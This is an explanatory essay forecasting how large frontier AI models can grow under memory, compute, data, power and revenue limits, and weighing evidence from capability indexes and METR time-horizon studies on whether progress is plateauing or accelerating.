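NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 chip packages and 14 terabytes of fast memory, which the chips can read in 24 milliseconds. Two racks take 36 milliseconds per pass and three take 48, so the model has to fit on two. Half of each rack's memory can hold 14 trillion weights at 4 bits, which makes the limit about 28 trillion. The same calculation gives 1.3 trillion for the standard server of 2023, which had eight chips and 0.64 terabytes of memory. Developers can exceed this limit by spreading a model over more machines and accepting slower or more expensive answers. DeepSeek did so with its V3 model, and had to restrict each token to experts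 on at most four servers during training.

Memory determines how large a model can be, while training compute and text determine how large a model is worth building. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The forecast assumes that the best number of training tokens per active parameter is 40 for a dense model, 120 for a model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time and 240 for one that uses a thirtieth. For 2026 it assumes a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and a model that uses an eighth of its weights:

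active parameters = √(1.3 × 10²⁷ / (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.3 trillion

The total is eight times that, or about 10 trillion, and the model would train on 160 trillion tokens.

A model that uses a smaller share of its weights at a time gets more out of the same compute. In the research behind the forecast, activating an eighth of the weights had about the same benefit as giving a dense model three times the compute, and activating a thirtieth had about the same benefit as six times the compute. But these designs also need more training data, which is limited. The forecast assumes that developers have 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text. A 2028 model would need 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times as many tokens as developers are assumed to have. To make up the difference, the forecast increases the number of active parameters and the number of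 passes through the data by the same factor, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters and trains on all the data 2.1 times.

| Year | Training compute (operations) | Share of weights active | Total parameters that the compute and text call for | Largest model the hardware can serve quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1/8 | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
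| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1/8 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1/8 | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1/8 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1/30 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1/30 | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1/30 | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/30 | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion or more |

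In this forecast, memory was a serious constraint only in 2024, which fits Erdil's estimate that models were small that year. The eightfold jump from 2027 to 2028 comes mostly from the assumed switch to models that use a thirtieth of their weights for each token. Open models such as V4 Pro already do this.

Serving cost depends mainly on active parameters. The 2028 model would have six times as many as the 2026 model, but newer chips should do the same arithmetic for a little over half the cost, so each token would cost about 3.3 times as much to serve. The forecast price is $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, compared with $10 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5. Lookup tables like Engram would loosen the memory limit further because they can stay in ordinary memory.

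### Doubts about the forecast

The forecast depends on chips that do not exist yet, a guess about how much text developers have, and the best ratio of text to parameters, which researchers measured on much smaller training runs. Even the figure for 2026 is uncertain. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that nobody would pretrain a model with 10²⁷ operations until 2027, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer.

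Erdil expected much slower growth than the forecast, which has frontier models growing 33-fold from 2025 to 2028. In December 2024, Erdil thought the next generation of models would probably be larger than GPT-4 and gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. Erdil calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 chips and write only 10 to 20 tokens a second. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that thinks for longer. The forecast's price for a much larger model is 18 times lower because it assumes newer chips and a smaller share of active parameters.

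DeepSeek's replacement of V4 Pro with the much smaller V4.1-Flash supports Erdil, at least until the planned V4.1-Pro appears.

If the forecast is roughly right, storage would soon stop being the main constraint. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 240 trillion parameters could hold 480 to 960 trillion bits, or 2.4 to 4.8 bits for each of 200 trillion distinct training tokens. The 2031 model would have room for 14 to 28 bits per token. Storing a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. The 2031 model could in principle store its entire training text word for word, although it would still need to see the text enough times to learn it.

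A tenth of the forecast growth would produce a 24-trillion-parameter model, with room for only 0.24 to 0.48 bits per token. Allen-Zhu and Li judged that Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, so a model of that size might or might not have room for everything worth learning.

### What more compute buys

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, and Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Journalists wrote that scaling had ended.

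The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, allows a fairer comparison. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, almost 9 points above the GPT-4o released nine months earlier and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, had scored 142.7 ten weeks before.

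Reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve. DeepSeek made R1 by adding it to V3, and less than a month after V3, R1 scored 6.6 points higher with the same number of parameters. By August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with 21 billion parameters, scored 136.8, within a point of GPT-4.5. Its 90% interval is wide, from 127.5 to 139.4, but a model that small would not have been near the frontier a year earlier.

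Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

These points explain why OpenAI stopped scaling pretraining for a while, but they don't show that each tenfold increase in pretraining still improves models as much as it used to. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4. If the forum forecast is right that GPT-4.5 used about 30 times as much compute, the gain is roughly 8 points per tenfold increase, but some of it came from two years of better data and methods. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

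The same question came up with Fable 5 in 2026. The Decoder judged that it cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous best model for a gain of about 6%. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored nearly 5 points higher than any other company's best model. Percentage gains on a test index are hard to interpret, but on the ECI Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. That seems worth twice the price for users with the hardest problems, but not for most others.

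Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend of the company's internal capability index, and credited more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This suggests that adding compute still improves models, although the company did not separate the two causes. These cases fit either a steady gain per tenfold increase in compute or a slowly shrinking one, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which.

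### Gains per year

The trend by year is clearer and shows no slowdown. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises 6 ECI points a year and the second rises 14.

Progress briefly appeared to stall in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June, and by mid-August no model had beaten it, while the trend line had risen to 164.5. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on release, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a value the trend line reaches in late September. Scores shift by a point or so when Epoch AI recalculates the index, so gaps of this size mean little. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that no model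 since then had held the lead for much more than three months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long the tasks take people. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Yearly growth had therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to 6.5-fold. Greenblatt also noted that training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps.

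Growth stayed fast after that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that forecast already seemed too low.

Two reanalyses checked METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore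 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the growth in earlier years easy, but it cannot explain growth beyond five hours.

Anthropic's models may be improving faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 study of the company's research. The study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI doing research. Epoch AI's scores show a roughly similar increase. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from there to Fable 5. Part of the speed-up came from catching up with OpenAI, which was 3 points ahead at the start of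 the second period.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in the same month. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The companies may be progressing differently or measuring progress differently, but neither reported slower progress.

Prices have also kept falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That 750-fold drop is unusually fast, since the estimated rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Falling prices alone can't rule out a plateau, because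 the best scores could stop rising while old scores kept getting cheaper. But they make larger models and longer reasoning more affordable, which helps ease the limits on size.

### Full tests and uncheckable work

Some apparent plateaus come from tests that have run out of hard questions. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, METR's set of tasks was nearly exhausted, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential trend continued on checkable work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier in November, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

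Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

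These low scores come from one point in time, so they don't show whether progress has slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. The ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests all rose two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

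The three faster measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress elsewhere may therefore be slower than the headline trends suggest. For example, it is hard to train a model to judge whether a test design is useful, because nobody can grade millions of attempts. This difficulty in training is the strongest evidence for a plateau in some kinds of work, and it has little to do with how many facts the weights can store.

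### Money, chips and power

The case for slower progress in the next few years rests on resources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because they started small. Together they had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

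After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, and the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world economy. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling that spending every year. The electricity supply has to grow too. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than ten in 2027. The forum forecast is that each leading company will use 40 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of 40 large nuclear reactors.

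Revenue pays for much of this. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. OpenAI's growth already shows signs of slowing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months.

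A resource limit of this kind would slow progress without stopping it. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, yearly gains from compute would halve, provided each tenfold increase still brought the same gain. The forum forecast already includes such a slowdown, with training compute growing about fourfold a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031. Its author expects about two-thirds as much improvement in the later three years as in the earlier two, which is less than half as much per year. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even with level spending, companies would add chips every year, use better chips over time, and train new models on the compute they already have.

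Faster research could offset some of the slowdown. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI can roughly double the pace of research without a matching rise in compute. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest claims that research depends on compute, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only in models larger than any yet trained, in which case slower growth in compute would slow their discovery.

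According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check this closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
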